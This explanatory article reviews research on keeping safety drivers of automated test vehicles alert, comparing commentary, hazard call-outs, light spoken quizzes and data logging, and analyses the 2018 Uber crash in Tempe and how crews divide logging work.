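# Commentary driving, hazard call-outs and light tasks for safety drivers of automated vehicles

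## What safety drivers do while the car drives itself

A safety driver is a trained person who sits at the controls of an automated vehicle during testing, watches how it drives, and takes over when it makes a mistake. Companies also call these people vehicle operators, test operators or fallback test drivers. The job is meant to be temporary, and developers remove the safety driver once they trust the system enough. The developer Nuro and the ride-hailing company Uber did so in November 2026, when they began driverless tests of their robotaxi in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (2026).

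Watching a car drive itself is hard. As the car improves, the safety driver has less to do and waits longer for the next mistake, which may still be serious. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, with a safety driver at the wheel. Giving safety drivers an extra task might help, such as naming hazards aloud, predicting the car's next move or answering simple questions. Whether these tasks keep attention on the road or draw it away is disputed. Researchers have rarely tested them on working safety drivers, so most of the evidence comes from police driver training, driving simulators and train cabs.

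### A shift at the controls

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's *AVSC Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection, Training, and Oversight* (2019), a voluntary guide from an industry group, defines the safety driver's job as anticipating a failure and controlling the vehicle if one occurs. Before the trip, managers brief the crew on software changes, known weaknesses, the route and the weather, and the crew checks the tyres, lights and sensors. The consortium suggests a 15-minute break for every two hours of automated driving and at least two people on board during early testing. After the trip, the crew reports what went wrong.

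While the car drives itself, the safety driver should monitor both the traffic and the vehicle's systems, according to the UK government's *Code of Practice* for trials of automated vehicles, and be able to resume control even if the system gives no warning. This matters because a car that fails to detect a pedestrian will not sound an alarm about one. The safety driver then has to notice the pedestrian, notice that the car is not responding, decide that it isn't going to, and act.

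Some safety drivers are told to wait before taking over, even when they are in doubt. Chu, Zong and colleagues (2023), in *Work with AI and Work for AI*, interviewed 26 current and former safety drivers from eight companies in China. A takeover there meant braking, accelerating or steering, and on most of the systems it switched the automation off. It also produced a record for the engineers, which led companies to give drivers different instructions. One driver's employer wanted staff to hold back, because taking over at the first odd movement would keep them from finding out what the car would have done. Another driver's manager told staff to take over promptly and never to probe the car's limits. The drivers said they ignored such guidance in an emergency and acted on instinct. But a driver who has been told to wait has already used some of the time available for a takeover, and any extra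 task has to fit into what remains.

### How this differs from ordinary driving

Manual driving requires constant small corrections to steering and speed, and a lapse of attention soon shows up as a drift in the lane. A safety driver loses that feedback while the car drives itself. According to Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues in *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework*, safety drivers at Waymo, the robotaxi company, do no navigating, path planning or controlling while the automation is driving. They still have to watch and assess their surroundings, and they also have to assess the car. They need a working idea of what it will do next, and each software update can make that idea out of date. One of the drivers whom Chu and colleagues interviewed needed about a year to get to know the car.

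Perhaps this is why 24 of the 26 said that supervising took much more attention than driving manually. Few reported that their attention faded, but they usually drove for no more than an hour at a time, on busy city streets. The researchers point out that people may not admit to an interviewer that they neglect a safety-critical job.

Like a safety driver, the owner of a partially automated car is supposed to supervise the whole time the car steers and controls its speed. But the owner is travelling somewhere, has usually had no special training, and doesn't answer to an employer for where they look. A safety driver's job is to supervise a prototype, with set hours, rules about phones and often a camera pointed at their face.

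In 2012 and 2013, Waymo, then still a Google project, tested an early motorway system without most of that structure. It lent the system to employees who had not worked on it, gave them two hours of training and told them to keep watching. Favaro and colleagues report incautious behaviour in 66% of sessions longer than 30 minutes, compared with 11% of those under 15 minutes. Some participants fell asleep, and by the end all of them had shown clear inattention, even though they knew the company was monitoring them. They were closer to car owners than to professional safety drivers, so the result is a poor guide to how often a trained crew lapses, but it does show that telling people to pay attention is not enough.

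People also can't be relied on to notice the problem themselves. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes a study at Macquarie University in Australia in which people using automated driving systems recognised hazards more slowly than people driving manually, and overestimated their own awareness and readiness.

### The vigilance decrement and underload

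In psychology, vigilance is the ability to stay focused over a long period while responding to infrequent, unpredictable signals. The longer people watch, the fewer signals they detect or the more slowly they respond. This decline, called the vigilance decrement, affects radar operators and baggage screeners. Greenlee and colleagues' *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018) was an early study showing that it also affects people who monitor the road during simulated automated driving.

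In the more recent *Boring but Demanding*, Mishler and Chen showed 117 students, all licensed drivers, a 45-minute video of a drive in a simulated partially automated car. An oncoming vehicle passed about every two seconds. Of the 1,350 vehicles, 68 strayed over the centre line, and the students had to press the space bar whenever they saw this happen. From the first quarter of the test to the last, the share of these hazards they caught fell from 98.7% to 93.8%, and their average response time rose from 1.03 to 1.11 seconds.

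The students' responses slowed only slightly, but their misses rose from about one hazard in 76 to one in 16 within a single session, which is more worrying. These averages cover everyone in the study, including two groups who answered an occasional spoken question. Pressing a space bar at a desk is very different from supervising a test car, and the students could not be hurt. They also had more than one hazard a minute to hold their attention, all of the same kind, whereas a safety driver may wait hours for an event that no one has described in advance.

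One proposed cause of the decrement is underload, in which a task demands so little that attention and performance suffer. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of partially automated driving on mental workload visual behavior and engagement*, note that partial automation turns the driver from an operator into a supervisor, which should lower the demands of driving. They add that mental workload can harm vigilance when it is too low as well as when it is too high. Other psychologists think that watching is tiring and gradually uses up attention. Adding a task should help if the cause is underload, but make the decrement worse if the cause is fatigue.

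Some lapses may have little to do with how long the driver has been working. Ahlström, Weidel and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the operator experience in automated shuttles*, fitted eye-tracking glasses to eight working safety drivers on slow passenger shuttles in Linköping, Sweden. The researchers marked places on the route where safe driving required a look in a particular direction. The drivers missed 21% of the required looks to the left, 38% to the right and 58% to the rear. They mostly rated themselves as alert. Their sleepiness rose a little over each hour of driving, but they divided their glances in almost the same way in the first and last hours of the shift. The missed looks therefore seem more likely to come from habit, or from trust built up over a year with the same vehicles, than from boredom later in the shift. If so, a task that only keeps the driver awake would not make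 the driver look more often.

### Five kinds of added activity

A secondary task is anything a driver does besides driving or supervising, whether or not it concerns the road. Five kinds might suit a safety driver, and their demands differ considerably.

| Activity | Eyes | Hands | Speech | Memory | About the road? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous commentary | On the road, searching for things to mention | Free | Nearly constant | Holding what to say next | Yes |
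| Triggered call-outs | On the road | Free | A few words at a time | The rule for when to speak | Yes |
| Predicting the car's actions | On the road, perhaps also the car's display | Free if spoken | A few words at a time | How the car behaved before | Yes, including the car itself |
| Light tasks unrelated to the road | Free if the task is spoken | Free if the answer is spoken | Short answers | General knowledge | No |
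| Data logging | Often on a screen or keypad | Often busy | Sometimes, by voice note | The event, until it is recorded | Yes, but about something already past |

In continuous commentary, or commentary driving, drivers say almost without pause what they see, what might happen and what they will do. A hazard call-out is a single statement about one hazard when it appears, such as "cyclist, left, may pull out". In risk-triggered commentary, the person speaks only after a cue defined in advance, as when train drivers talk themselves through a restrictive signal.

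In response to a prediction prompt, the driver says what the car or another road user will do next. This is the closest task to what a safety driver has to work out anyway, because a mistaken prediction is an early sign that the car is doing something wrong or that the driver misunderstands it. Light tasks are not meant to help directly with monitoring the road. Mishler and Chen gave some of their students yes-or-no questions to answer aloud, such as whether January is the first month of the year.

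Data logging means recording, tagging or describing events for the engineers. Unlike the other tasks, its purpose is to collect data, and any effect on alertness is incidental. It is already part of the work. Some of the Chinese safety drivers recorded data as well as supervising, depending on how their company divided the duties.

Real procedures combine these kinds of activity. As Favaro and colleagues describe Waymo's approach, safety drivers may comment on the drive or label what they see when they choose to. If they have not interacted with the car for a while, software can play a spoken question, such as one about current driving conditions, which they answer by pressing a button on the steering wheel. They may ignore any question, and must be able to do so when safety requires it. If they repeatedly miss questions, a support worker may contact them, so the questions also serve as a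 check on whether the driver is still alert.

### Measuring the effect

Studies often measure the share of hazards a person detects. They also need to count false alarms, because someone who reported everything as a hazard would get a perfect detection score. Hazard perception tests use video to score both detection and speed. Response time runs from the start of a hazard to some sign that the person has noticed it, usually a button press. Takeover time runs from a warning, or from the moment the car starts to make a mistake, to the driver's first real braking or steering. Takeover time is more relevant to safety, and it includes any hesitation while the driver judges whether the car will correct itself.

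Gaze is the easiest of the four to record on a working shift, but also the easiest to misread. Ahlström and colleagues caution that an eye tracker records where people look, which may not be what they have taken in, and misses what they notice in their peripheral vision. A commentary procedure could make drivers look around more without making them take over any earlier.

Delays in these studies are often fractions of a second, but a car can travel several metres in that time. At 30 mph it covers 13.4 metres every second, so a delay of 0.4 seconds adds about 5.4 metres before the brakes begin to act. If a prompt driver, braking firmly at 7 metres per second squared, would stop just short of a pedestrian, a driver who brakes equally hard but 0.4 seconds later would hit the pedestrian at about 19 mph. The slowing that Mishler and Chen measured, less than a tenth of a second, adds a little over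 one metre at 30 mph. The Linköping shuttles average about 13 km/h, and at that speed a 0.4-second delay adds only about 1.4 metres.

### The case for a task and the case against

Supporters of an added task argue that when safety drivers have nothing to do for long stretches, their attention can drift to a phone or they can become sleepy. They think it is better to have drivers talk about the road, or at least answer a short question. Talking also helps a colleague or supervisor notice a lapse in attention that would otherwise be silent, because they can hear the driver go quiet.

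The objection is that seeing, choosing words and remembering a rule all use attention the driver needs for watching. Drivers are also likely to have the least time to speak when there is most to report, and one who is finishing a sentence about a parked van may react late to the child behind it. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium tends towards this view. It makes safe operation the safety driver's sole responsibility and wants conversation in the car kept to that subject. Read literally, its guidance would allow a hazard call-out but not the question about January.

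The effect of an extra task depends largely on how busy the driver already is. If the Chinese safety drivers are right that supervising in city traffic takes all their attention, an extra task there would help little and would draw attention away from supervising. On an empty road at the end of a long shift, drivers may have attention to spare, and the same task could help.

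## Whether a light extra task keeps a driver alert

Whether a task helps a driver on an empty road depends on why attention fades there, and psychologists still disagree about the cause. They have studied the problem since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth, working for the Royal Air Force, measured the decline in attention over time, or vigilance decrement, in people watching a clock-like display, as Chan recounts in *Benefits and Cost of Dual-Tasking in a Vigilance Task* (2008).

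### Why attention might fade

Underload may hurt performance by reducing a person's capacity for attention. In *Malleable attentional resources theory*, Young and Stanton treat this capacity as elastic, whereas many theories treat it as fixed. In a related review, they attribute the harm of underload to capacity shrinking to match a falling workload.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an emergency takes 70 units of attention and a busy driver has 100. After half an hour with little to do, a safety driver's capacity might be down to 60, which is too little. A small task that uses 10 units but keeps capacity at 85 leaves 75, which is enough. A bigger task that uses 40 units and keeps capacity at 95 leaves only 55, so the safety driver would be worse off than with no task, unless they could drop it as soon as the emergency began.

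Mishler and Chen review evidence for the rival explanation, that watching is tiring. People rate vigilance tasks as demanding and stressful, and their performance declines more steeply when the task is harder. In a follow-up to their 2018 study of simulated automated driving, Greenlee and colleagues made hazards harder to locate and traffic pass faster, and people detected fewer hazards. If fatigue is the cause, an added task should do the most harm when it also uses the eyes or working memory, the small store of what a person is currently thinking about.

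A third explanation is that bored people start to daydream, which also takes up attention, and they may not notice they are doing it. In *Driving and Multitasking*, Nijboer, Borst and colleagues (2016) compare a light task to doodling, which can improve memory of dull material, perhaps because it reduces daydreaming. The light task would still interfere with driving, but less than daydreaming does. If this explanation is right, the task need not concern the road, and even listening to the radio might be enough.

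More than one of these explanations could be right. A tired watcher may start daydreaming because watching has become an effort. A question from outside might then interrupt the daydream but also add to the effort.

### Staying awake

Light tasks have their clearest effect on drowsiness. *How to Counteract Driver Fatigue during Conditional Automated Driving* (Loew, Kurpiers and colleagues, 2024) reviews 12 studies of ways to keep people alert in conditional automation, where the driver may look away from the road until the car asks them to take over. In an experiment by Jarosch and colleagues, 73 people spent half an hour either answering quiz questions on a touchscreen or watching a screen for a particular letter. The letter watchers grew sleepier, judging by their own ratings and by how much their eyelids closed, but the quiz players did not. An hour of Tetris also kept people more awake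 than doing nothing, as did a voice assistant. Letting people choose their own activity worked less well, and some still became tired.

A short quiz can also revive people who are already drowsy. *Strategies for Combating Drowsy Driving Using Adaptive Workload and Secondary Task Countermeasures* describes a study in which 30 normally rested drivers steered a simulator themselves for three hours. Whenever an experimenter detected a drowsy episode, the driver got five minutes of trivia, heavier steering or music. Trivia restored alertness 87% of the time, heavier steering 98% and music 68%. But the drivers averaged nearly nine drowsy episodes each, about one every 20 minutes, so the relief evidently didn't last.

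Results from brain recordings are more mixed. In *A strategically timed verbal task improves performance and neurophysiological alertness*, Atchley, Chan and Gregersen had students drive manually for 90 minutes in a simulator, on a flat rural highway with little traffic. They analysed 40 drivers in four groups of ten, after discarding data from 29 others because of movement and equipment faults. One group had no extra task, and another listened to a radio show. The other two did a word-association task, in which they heard a word every four seconds and replied with whatever single word came to mind. One of these, the late group, did the task only in the last of nine ten-minute blocks. The other, the "continuous" group, did it throughout the first block and then for two minutes in each later block.

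When the late group started talking, their score on an alertness index based on electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity from the scalp, improved by about a quarter. No other group's score changed significantly. In that final block, the late talkers were significantly more alert than the radio listeners but not than the drivers with no task. On a questionnaire, all four groups reported feeling much less engaged after the drive than before it, with no significant difference between groups. The late talkers may therefore have become more alert without feeling it.

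Being more awake doesn't necessarily make someone quicker to take over. In *Highly automated driving*, Weinbeer, Baur and colleagues took 31 Audi employees along a German motorway in a car with a dummy steering wheel, while an investigator behind a curtain acted as the automation. With relaxing music and no caffeine, 63% became extremely drowsy, a level marked by eye closures of four seconds or more. Nine people had usable times for every level of drowsiness tested. On average, they put their hands on the wheel 1.74 seconds after a takeover request when alert and 1.49 seconds after one when extremely drowsy, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most of the studies that Loew and colleagues reviewed found that an activity reduced drowsiness but did not change takeover performance.

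These results are less reassuring for a safety driver. The Audi employees got a sound and a message telling them to act, and the manoeuvre was simple, whereas a safety driver has to notice the problem first. At 30 mph a car travels about 54 metres during a four-second eye closure, and a person who would have woken to a chime can miss a pedestrian in that time.

### Keeping to the lane

Much of the evidence for talking at the wheel comes from how steadily people steer, usually measured by the standard deviation of lane position, which shows how far the car wanders around its average place in the lane. In the 90-minute drive, the late group's figure fell from 51 to 38 centimetres when they began the word task in the final block. In that block, it was 55 centimetres for drivers with no task, 49 for the continuous group and 46 for the radio listeners. Atchley and Chan reported a similar pattern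 in 2011 for a drive of about 25 minutes, in which a word task improved driving when it began near the end but not when it ran throughout.

Atchley and colleagues conclude that the timing matters and that constant talking removes the benefit, but their experiment doesn't quite show this. They report that the continuous group talked for only two minutes of the final block, while the late group seems to have talked throughout. The late group may have steered better because they were talking more during that block, regardless of what they had done earlier.

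A smaller experiment gives another reason for doubt. In *Potential Benefits of a Concurrent Verbal Task When Feeling Fatigued*, Chan and Atchley had 12 young drivers each make three 90-minute manual drives behind another car. The extra task was to listen to 20-second stories and retell them, which took about four minutes of each ten-minute block. Starting the task in the last block cut drivers' side-to-side wander from 49 to 41 centimetres and halved the number of times they strayed out of the lane. But the wander was almost the same, at 42 centimetres, when the same people had been retelling stories since the start. Drivers did keep a longer following distance with the late start, about 38 metres compared with 33, but at 75 mph the difference is only about an eighth of a second.

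Nijboer and colleagues tested 48 people, also driving manually. Half drove on a road with nothing to overtake, and half had to overtake about two cars a minute. Everyone drove for half an hour under each of four conditions: no extra task, a radio talk show, a spoken quiz about a talk show, and a similar quiz read from a tablet. The tablet quiz led to the worst driving on almost every measure. Drivers did slightly better with the radio or the spoken quiz than with no extra task, but most of these differences were not significant, and Nijboer and colleagues call the benefit tentative. They had expected people driving in traffic to do best with no extra task, but this did not happen. They suggest that the traffic may have been too repetitive to prevent daydreaming.

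Steadier steering doesn't always mean the driver is more attentive. Atchley and colleagues acknowledge that talking may make people less aware of small drifts, so they make fewer corrections and the car runs straighter. They think this could explain why the continuous group steered well early in the drive, when EEG showed no gain in alertness. For the late group, they prefer the explanation that talking woke the drivers up, partly because the EEG changed at the same time.

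A driver can also hold a steady position while partly out of the lane. In an earlier simulator study, *Effects of Cell Phone Conversations on Driver Performance*, Chan and Atchley gave manual drivers a word-association task on a 25-minute highway trip with gusts of wind. Shortly before the last gust, drivers who had just started talking varied their position less than those who had talked all along, but they appeared to be driving partly in the next lane. Lane keeping matters even less for a safety driver, because the car does the steering.

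### Noticing a rare hazard

Talking looked much worse in the same study when the measure was what drivers noticed. The study's 30 students passed five restaurant billboards without knowing they would have to recall them. Those who drove in silence remembered 3.0 on average, and those who talked throughout remembered 1.7. Results were similar on the 90-minute drive, where drivers with no task recalled 64% and those who talked throughout recalled 34%. The late talkers did as well as the silent drivers in both experiments, but they had passed all or most of the billboards before they started talking, so their scores are weak evidence of what drivers notice while talking.

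Missing a billboard is harmless, and drivers may sensibly ignore one. Chan and Atchley also tested a real hazard, a parked car that pulled out when the driver was one second away. The groups avoided it equally well. With only ten people in each group, that result is weak evidence that talking is safe. At 65 mph the driver also had only 29 metres to react, so even an attentive person could have done little. Chan and Atchley concluded that the benefits of conversation did not outweigh its drawbacks. Chan concluded the same after two laboratory vigilance tests. People who talked throughout those tests improved with time, but only to about the level of someone whose vigilance had already declined.

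Larger samples don't show faster reactions either. In a study from the 2024 review, Neubauer and colleagues tested 180 people and found that a trivia game or a hands-free phone conversation improved their control of the vehicle but didn't make them respond faster to a sudden event.

The best evidence that a light task helps people notice hazards comes from Mishler and Chen's study, in which students watched a 45-minute video for oncoming cars crossing the centre line. Watching without driving is closer to a safety driver's job than steering down a highway is. A third of the students had no extra task, a third answered eight general-knowledge questions at unpredictable times, and a third answered eight questions about the road scene.

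The students who were asked general-knowledge questions detected 98.0% of the 68 hazards, compared with 94.5% for those with no task, or roughly one miss per person instead of four. The difference appeared in the second half of the session, when detection had fallen further in the other groups. The general-knowledge questions did not make responses significantly faster, and questions about the road scene did not improve detection.

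Mishler and Chen think the road questions may also have made people more alert, but cancelled the benefit by making them look elsewhere. The signs and objects in those questions were on the right of the road, while the dangerous cars came from the opposite lane. A spoken question about January did not require people to look at anything.

Mishler and Chen's data fit both boredom and fatigue. Over the session, participants became worse at telling a dangerous car from a harmless one, which researchers often read as a sign that attention is running out. They also became more reluctant to press the bar, which suggests disengagement. The group given general-knowledge questions did better on both measures. A simpler explanation for the reluctance is that hazards came more often during practice than in the main test, so participants may have learned to expect fewer. But that should have affected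 all three groups, so it can't easily explain why one did better. Mishler and Chen advise caution with both measures because participants raised so few false alarms.

The experiment didn't test an important risk of the extra task, because no question ever coincided with a hazard and nobody had to choose between answering and responding to the hazard. A supervisor in a test car can avoid asking questions at a busy junction, but can't know when a pedestrian is about to step out.

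### When a light task has helped

The experiments differ most in how much people had to do, when they did it, and whether they had to look away from the road.

| Extra task | Who controlled the car | When and how long | Senses used | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word association (Atchley and colleagues) | Participant | Last 10 of 90 minutes | Hearing and speech | Steadier steering; better EEG index |
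| Retelling stories (Chan and Atchley) | Participant | About 4 of the last 10 minutes, in a 90-minute drive | Hearing and speech | Steadier steering |
| General-knowledge questions (Mishler and Chen) | Simulated automation | Eight questions in 45 minutes | Hearing and speech | Fewer missed hazards |
| Radio quiz (Nijboer and colleagues) | Participant | 30 minutes | Hearing and buttons | Small, uncertain benefit |
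| Tablet quiz (Nijboer and colleagues) | Participant | 30 minutes | Sight and buttons | Worse driving |
| Touchscreen quiz (in the review by Loew and colleagues) | Conditional automation | 30 minutes | Sight and touch | Less drowsiness; takeover unchanged |

An extra task seems most useful once monotony has set in. Loew and colleagues recommend waiting until the person is already tired, partly because people find an unnecessary task annoying. This advice is harder to apply to a safety driver, who may already have missed something by the time an observer can see drowsiness. Mishler and Chen spread their questions over most of the session, so nobody had to spot fatigue first. Such questions might suit a quiet motorway but not busy streets.

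Drivers also need to be able to delay an answer. In Nijboer and colleagues' study, when a quiz question came up early in an overtaking manoeuvre, about two-thirds of responses came after the manoeuvre was over. Participants were delaying their answers to protect their driving, though their overtaking still suffered with the tablet quiz. A procedure that penalises late answers would discourage such delays.

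A very small amount of the extra task may be enough. Mishler and Chen asked one question about every five or six minutes, and the trivia sessions for drowsy drivers lasted five minutes. Loew and colleagues suggest continuing an activity for as long as possible, because monotony returns when it stops, but their advice is for people who are allowed to stop watching the road. For someone who must keep watching, the poor billboard recall is a reason to keep the task short. None of these experiments lasted longer than about three hours at a stretch, so they don't show whether the same questions would still work late in a shift or after months of hearing them.

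Spoken tasks that demand little memory have the best record. A touchscreen quiz or a game of Tetris can keep someone awake in conditional automation, where looking away is allowed, but a safety driver who plays either has stopped supervising the car. Speaking leaves the eyes free, although a driver working out a difficult answer may look at a hazard without noticing it. The general-knowledge questions that helped the students in Mishler and Chen's study needed only a yes or no answer.

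## Who should log data: the Uber crash in Tempe and how crews divide the work

Many safety drivers already have the extra task of logging what went wrong, so that engineers have a record. A supervisor can save a quiz question for an empty road, but a driver has to log an event after it happens, which is often a bad moment to look away.

The car can't produce all of these records itself. According to *Mutual Benefit* (2024), a paper on sharing test data with the public, companies usually ask safety drivers to log failures even when they didn't need to take over, such as when the car loses track of its position or detects an object that isn't there. The software can't flag its own false detections. The driver can spot them only by comparing the car's display of detected objects with the road outside, so logging them takes the driver's eyes off the road even before there is anything to record.

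Sensors also can't record how a ride felt. *Developing IncidentUI* (2023) describes an app for logging events that someone on board thought worth noting even though the automation stayed on, such as an uncomfortable manoeuvre or an animal crossing the road. A co-pilot presses a button and fills in a short survey on the cause and the discomfort. Uber used to divide the work in a similar way, but stopped a few months before one of its cars killed someone.

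### The crash in Tempe

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's automated driving system hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The safety driver, aged 44, was alone in the car, which had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, spent 20 months on the case. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), times events to a fraction of a second because the car had stored its own decisions and filmed the driver.

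While the car drove itself, Uber required its safety drivers to watch the road and the automated system, keep their hands just above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake, take over in an emergency, and report unusual events. They reported events by "tagging" them on a tablet in the middle of the dashboard. A tag could mark an odd action by the car, an equipment fault, or something outside, such as a stopped school bus.

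Uber had tried to keep the tablet simple by allowing only tags that took one or two touches while the car was moving, and drivers were supposed to wait until it was safe to enter one. But after a driver took over from the automated system, two icons appeared for ten seconds so the driver could mark whether the situation had been hazardous. The driver might well still be steering by hand during those ten seconds.

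Until the autumn of 2017, two people shared this work, whom the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* calls the pilot and the co-pilot. The pilot watched everything the car did and took over when necessary. The co-pilot looked out for abnormal driving, called out road signs, helped to navigate, talked to the base, and had a laptop for following the car's path and annotating events. Uber then combined the two jobs. It told the NTSB that the tablet had made tagging simple enough for one person and that the change let it run more cars. The driver in the crash had begun her training as a tagger and had been working under the one-person system for less than five months.

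The table shows the last few seconds before the crash.

| Seconds before impact | The car | The driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Travelling at 44 mph | Looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian and labels her a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Label switches between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down; from 3.9 seconds, an attentive driver would have had her in view on a straight road |
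| 2.6 | Label changes to bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.2 | System recognises an emergency and holds off braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding off | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travelling at 39 mph | Starts to steer left |

The driver braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Uber had programmed the one-second wait because it worried about the car braking hard for false alarms. No alert sounded when the wait began. Uber had also set the car to switch off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar might interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, that braking system avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 versions of the crash. With it switched off, the pedestrian's safety depended almost entirely on the driver.

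### Whether tagging distracted the driver

The driver told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records contradict this. She last touched it about 19 minutes earlier, when the system warned that it was about to disengage. She took control, tagged the event and switched the automation back on. After that, nothing on the tablet required a response. Her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB concluded that her phone had distracted her, so the crash is not evidence that tagging causes lapses.

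She also looked away for much longer than any tag would have required. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time, or nearly 11 minutes, looking down towards where she had put the phone. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, long enough for a car at 45 mph to cover about a third of a mile. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, seven of them for three seconds or more.

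If anything, the crash shows that a duty to tag events does little to keep a bored driver attentive. The driver had nothing to do on the tablet in those 19 minutes, and she had already completed this loop 73 times in automated mode. The NTSB found no evidence that she was tired and attributed her behaviour to automation complacency, in which people stop checking a system properly because it rarely fails. A task that arises only when something goes wrong leaves the driver idle the rest of the time. Mishler and Chen's spoken questions, by contrast, came whether or not anything happened on the road.

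The tablet may have made her phone use harder to detect, though the NTSB doesn't argue this. The phone was below the tablet, out of the camera's view. Investigators found a slot there that could have held it at a good angle for the driver. When the job includes looking down at a screen, a supervisor watching the video can't easily tell a glance at the tablet from a glance at a phone beneath it. In this case, investigators needed the tablet's touch records to rule out tagging.

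Uber managers usually checked the video only after someone had reported a possible infraction. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 drivers breaking the phone policy, retrained nine and dismissed nine. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed footage of the driver involved in the crash, who had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

According to the NTSB, removing the second person increased the demands on the driver and took away a layer of protection. The loss of protection is the more convincing explanation for this crash, since the driver wasn't tagging data when it happened. A colleague in the next seat would probably have noticed the television show, and the driver would have known that. But this is a judgement about one case. The NTSB did not compare the attention of drivers in one-person and two-person crews, and it doesn't say how many of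 the 18 drivers with phone violations were working alone.

A legitimate tag could still have contributed to a crash like this one. Suppose an attentive driver had looked at the tablet for two seconds, starting just as the car came out of the bend, 3.9 seconds before impact. She would have looked up with 1.9 seconds left. The real driver began to steer about a second after looking up. If the attentive driver had taken as long to start braking, she would have braked for 0.9 seconds. With the hardest braking that police measured for this car, that would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to roughly 20 mph. This hypothetical case is the best argument from Tempe against asking a lone driver to use a screen.

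### What screens do to drivers' attention

Research on other drivers suggests that glances at a screen get longer when the car does some of the driving. *How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements?* (2022) analysed about 10,000 sequences of touchscreen use on real roads. The average glance at the screen was 12% longer than in manual driving when the car handled either steering or speed, and 20% longer when it handled both. Drivers were also more likely to use the screen.

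These were not safety drivers, who have training and a supervisor, but the result suggests that developers should time logging tasks with the automation on. A tag that takes a 1.5-second glance in manual driving might take 1.8 seconds in partial automation. At 45 mph, the car would travel another six metres before the driver looked up.

Two experiments in real cars measured how quickly drivers take over when they are busy with another task. In *Real-World Evaluation of the Impact of Automated Driving System Technology* (2021), people did secondary tasks in a car driven by OpenPilot, a driver-assistance program, at 30 or 50 km/h. A phone sounded a takeover request 30 seconds after the automation started. Reaction times depended on the task and the car's speed. In *Vehicle Automation Field Test* (2020), people read a tongue-twister aloud from a phone, or typed one into it, while a car kept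 its lane on an empty test track. The task again affected how quickly they took over.

Both experiments tested drivers using screens under fairly easy conditions. In the first, a sound told people when to act, which a safety driver can't count on, and they had been supervising for only half a minute. But typing a tongue-twister is much more demanding than touching an icon once. It is closer to writing a sentence about why the car braked, which is a good reason to leave such sentences until the car has stopped.

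The clearest comparison of screen and spoken tasks is still Nijboer and colleagues' study of manual driving, in which the tablet quiz made driving worse and the spoken quiz did not. Some of the tablet's disadvantage came from having to look at it, and a safety driver also has to look at a tagging screen to use it.

### Other ways to make the record

A company can avoid most of this cost, because the driver doesn't have to make the whole record, or make it immediately.

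| Method | Cost to the driver's attention | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Driver taps a tablet | Eyes and a hand leave the driving position | The glance often comes just after something has gone wrong |
| Colleague logs events | Some listening and talking | A second wage; the colleague may be looking at a laptop when needed as a lookout |
| Driver presses one button on the steering wheel | A brief decision, with no need to look | Gives the time of an event, but not what it was |
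| Driver speaks a short note | Eyes stay free, but choosing words takes attention | The driver is describing the past while traffic moves on |
| Car records everything and staff review it later | None | Staff may not know where to look, and the car can't record what only a person noticed |

The car should record as much as possible automatically. The UK government recommends that test vehicles record, at least ten times a second, whether the automation is on, how the car is moving, what it is doing with the steering and brakes, and what its sensors detect nearby. It also recommends recording every intervention by the safety driver and when it happened. If the car records the moment of a takeover, the driver only has to explain the reason, and can do so later.

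The Tempe crash shows the limits of automatic recording. Investigators could use the sensor data to reconstruct the crash almost frame by frame. But the system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, even though it repeatedly changed its classification of the pedestrian. An engineer who searched only for fault messages would have found nothing. A better search might look for any object whose label keeps changing, but someone has to think of that rule first, so human reports remain useful for problems that nobody has thought to search for.

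A single button fills part of this gap. The driver presses it when something seems odd, and someone looks at the recording later. The driver doesn't have to press it immediately if the recorder saves enough of what came before. For crashes and other incidents, the UK government suggests saving at least the 30 seconds before the event and the 15 seconds after it. If a company used the same window for ordinary tags, a driver could deal with a cyclist first and press the button 20 seconds later without losing the event. Uber told drivers to tag as soon as possible, which put more pressure on them than this kind of recording requires.

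The driver can add the explanation after the drive. In a 2019 trial in Greenwich, London, the research company TRL put a steward in the front passenger seat to note and time-stamp incidents and near misses. The safety driver completed the full report at the end of the session, according to TRL's *Smart Mobility Living Lab Shared Research Programme* (2019). The driver may have forgotten the details by then, especially after a long shift with many small events, but a time stamp and video should help. Uber's crews already had a debrief of 10 to 15 minutes after each shift and could have done some of this work then.

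A spoken note captures the details while they are fresh. "Braked for shadow" takes about a second to say and is enough for an engineer to understand a recording. Saying it is much less demanding than the continuous word tasks that made students remember fewer billboards. However, a driver who has to explain the car's behaviour in full sentences is doing something closer to commentary driving, which has drawbacks. The UK government asks companies to consider recording audio and video, so some test vehicles may already have a microphone that could record notes. Notes should be optional, as they are at Waymo, because a driver who can skip a note has no reason to finish one in an emergency.

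For a lone driver, the most sensible arrangement is probably automatic recording, one button the driver can find by touch, and an explanation once the car is parked. This recommendation is based on what each method requires of the driver's eyes, hands and memory. It would need testing on working safety drivers, particularly because even with a button, the driver needs a moment to judge whether an event is worth recording.

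### What a second person adds

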